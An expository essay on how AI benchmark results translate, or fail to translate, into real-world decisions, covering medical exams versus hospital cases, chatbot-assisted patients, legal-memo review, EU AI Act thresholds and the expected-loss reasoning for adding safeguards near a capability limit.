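MedQA was a poor guide to which model to choose. Llama 3 scored 17 points below GPT-4 on MedQA and 20 points above it on the real cases. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.06, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. This is therefore weak evidence that MedQA can't rank models.

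The hospital data may partly explain this result. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowers its score without showing that it lacked the knowledge. The exam also lists possible answers, unlike the hospital notes. Two patients on the same drug may have little else in common, and Alaa and colleagues accept that a better measure of similarity might give different results. They would like hospitals to run such checks on public benchmarks and publish only the results, so that patients' records stay in the hospital.

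### When a person stands between the model and the result

In a hospital comparison the model still gives the final answer, but members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms decide for themselves what to do next. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such decisions with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received a description of a patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and had to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

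When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and the control group did better than that. The chatbots made no clear difference to people's choice of a course of action. The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how people did. Simulated participants, played by a language model, didn't predict the human results well either.

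*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) splits the fall in accuracy from 95% to 34% into steps. Accuracy drops to 83% when the model gets a patient's own message instead of the doctors' description, and to 64% when the information comes out over a conversation. A better benchmark could include both conditions and so account for those 31 points. The other 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, which nobody can learn from the model's replies alone.

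The split is rough, because how much each of the two changes contributes depends on which one the researchers make first, and the 30 points are what remains. But it fits the trial, in which the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of the conversations and many participants then left it out of their answer. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but patients can still ignore their good advice.

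### Sound steps that don't add up

It is tempting to fill such gaps with a separate study. A law firm might know that a model does well on a legal benchmark, and also that its lawyers catch most errors in drafts, and infer that the finished work will be good. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this can fail even if both findings are correct. He writes the principle as

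Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

which means that good evidence for one inference and good evidence for the next don't add up to good evidence for the two in sequence.

One reason is that the studies may leave part of the task untested. In an example from the paper, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. But the tool has to find the texts itself, and on 20% of requests it misses a case that decides the matter. Nobody notices, because every citation in the draft is real. A fifth of the finished memos are therefore seriously defective, even though both percentages are correct. Reynolds proposes that evaluators record the system, kind of cases, conditions, outcome and period for each study. Comparing those records in this example would show that the benchmark didn't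 test searching and the lawyers didn't check for omissions.

Studies can also match on all five points and still mislead. Suppose a strong and a weak system each draft 100 memos. The strong one, which has the higher benchmark score, produces 10 faulty drafts and the weak one 40. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 faulty drafts, or 90%. If we apply that rate to both systems, we would expect reviewers to miss one faulty draft from the strong system and four from the weak one. But the strong system's errors may be subtle omissions, while the weak one invents cases that lawyers easily spot. If reviewers catch 7 of the strong system's 10 faulty drafts and 38 of the weak one's 40, they miss three from the strong system and only two from the weak one. The prediction then ranks the systems' finished memos in the wrong order, even though the benchmark ranked the drafts correctly and the overall review rate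 was accurate.

In symbols, with B for the benchmark score, D for the state of the draft and Z for the state of the finished memo:

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The review study gives P(Z | D), the probability of a final result for a given kind of draft. The formula needs P(Z | D, B), which also takes the benchmark score into account. The two are interchangeable if the score adds no information about the final result once the state of the draft is known, but in the example it adds a good deal.

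Reynolds agrees that Kane's theory already covers this, because a complete argument would list "reviewers catch the same share of errors from every system" among its assumptions. He says his contribution is a procedure for finding such assumptions when different organisations have produced the evidence. The claim is modest but useful, since a developer normally runs the benchmark and a customer normally knows how its own staff check the results.

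The firm can also leave the benchmark out and test the finished memos on its own cases. Reynolds gives an invented example with 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get. After review, one memo about termination clauses is defective, and 18 about notice are. The firm has decided beforehand to accept a defect rate of at most 3%, and to be 95% confident of it. The termination memos pass, because with one defect in 200 the upper limit on the true rate is 2.35%. The notice memos clearly fail. The firm can't conclude from this whether the model is good at legal reasoning in general, but it doesn't need to know that. It does need to repeat the test when the model or the database changes.

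### Where a limit comes from

The firm could not determine from the 400 memos whether to accept 3%, 1% or 5%. As Reynolds says, it has to justify both the 3% and the 95% by the consequences and costs of its options. Cizek calls this step justifying the use of a score and separates it from validation. Governments and AI companies face the same step on a larger scale.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a count that is hard to dispute but only a rough guide to what the model can do. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model under the criteria in Annex XIII, which include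 benchmarks and other evaluations of the model's capabilities, its size, its training data and computation, and the number of its users. The Act sets numerical thresholds for things that officials can count, such as operations and business users, but it sets none for benchmark scores and leaves their interpretation to the Commission.

Companies' own safety frameworks also tend to describe the limit in words. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. Evaluations supply evidence, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. Such a limit leaves open how sure the company must be that a model has crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against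 weapons misuse. The company had not established that the model needed them, but said it could no longer rule that out.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a regulator requires safeguards for any model whose true score on a test of dangerous knowledge is above 60. The true score is the model's average over a very large set of similar questions. If a model scores 58, with a standard error of 3, its developer might say that it needs no safeguards because 58 is below the limit.

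The limit of 60 is 2 points, or 2/3 of a standard error, above the estimate. About 25% of a normal distribution lies above that point. So there is about a one in four chance that the true score exceeds 60, if every true score seemed equally likely before the test (a flat prior).

Whether 25% is too high depends on how bad each mistake would be. A false alarm means adding safeguards that the model doesn't need, which costs money and annoys legitimate users. A miss means leaving out safeguards that it does need. Assign a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 10 to a miss, and let p be the chance that the true score is above the limit. The expected loss is then 10p without safeguards and 1 − p with them. Adding safeguards gives the lower expected loss when 10p > 1 − p, which means p is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 25%, the expected loss is 2.5 without safeguards and 0.75 with them, so the developer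 should add them even though the model scored below the limit.

Other costs give other answers:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Add safeguards if the chance exceeds | Estimated score at which this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60 |
| 2 | 33% | 58.7 |
| 10 | 9% | 56 |
| 100 | 1% | 53 |

At an estimate of 58, the decision about safeguards changes when a miss is about three times as bad as a false alarm. Two people could agree completely about the test and still disagree about the safeguards because one thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is ten times as bad. Further testing of the model would not settle their disagreement about how bad a miss is.

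More testing can still change the decision in other ways. Four times as many questions would reduce the standard error to 1.5. If the estimate stayed at 58, the chance of being over the limit would drop to about 9%, the break-even point for a ratio of 10. A developer who thinks the safeguards are unnecessary therefore has a reason to pay for a longer test.

The standard error covers only random variation in which questions were chosen. If the harness lacked a tool that real users will have, and this lowered the score by 2 points, the better estimate is 60 and the chance is 50%. If earlier evidence had suggested a true score of about 52, with a standard deviation of 3, combining it with the test would give an estimate of 55 and a chance of less than 1%. The developer might cite its older models' scores as such evidence, but a regulator could reply that developers build new models to be better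 than the old ones.

### Who answers for the number and who for the limit?

The evaluators should justify the 58 and the 3, and any claim that the test measures dangerous knowledge rather than, say, a willingness to answer. They are also partly responsible for the limit of 60. Somebody presumably chose it because models above that level seemed able to give real help to an attacker. That is a prediction, like the one from MedQA to patients, and it needs the same kind of evidence. But experts in testing have no special authority on how much help is too much, or how many false alarms are worth one miss, because those questions are about what people value.

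Under the EU Act, elected lawmakers chose the figure of 10²⁵ operations and the Commission has to defend its designations, although much of the evidence about a model is likely to come from its developer. Under a company's own framework, the same organisation may write the limit, run the tests and decide what follows. It also bears most of the losses from false alarms, through delays and lost customers, while strangers may suffer most of the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss causes a loss of 10 to society but only 1 to the company. If the company counts only its own losses, it will add safeguards only when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 50%, and so it will release the model with a score of 58 without them. The company could report that score honestly, and an audit of the test would not reveal that it had ignored other people's losses.

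An evaluator who worries about the model might make the opposite mistake, choosing the harshest defensible settings and reporting 61. She may be right that the model needs safeguards, but she has made the policy choice herself, and the people responsible for it can't tell that she has.
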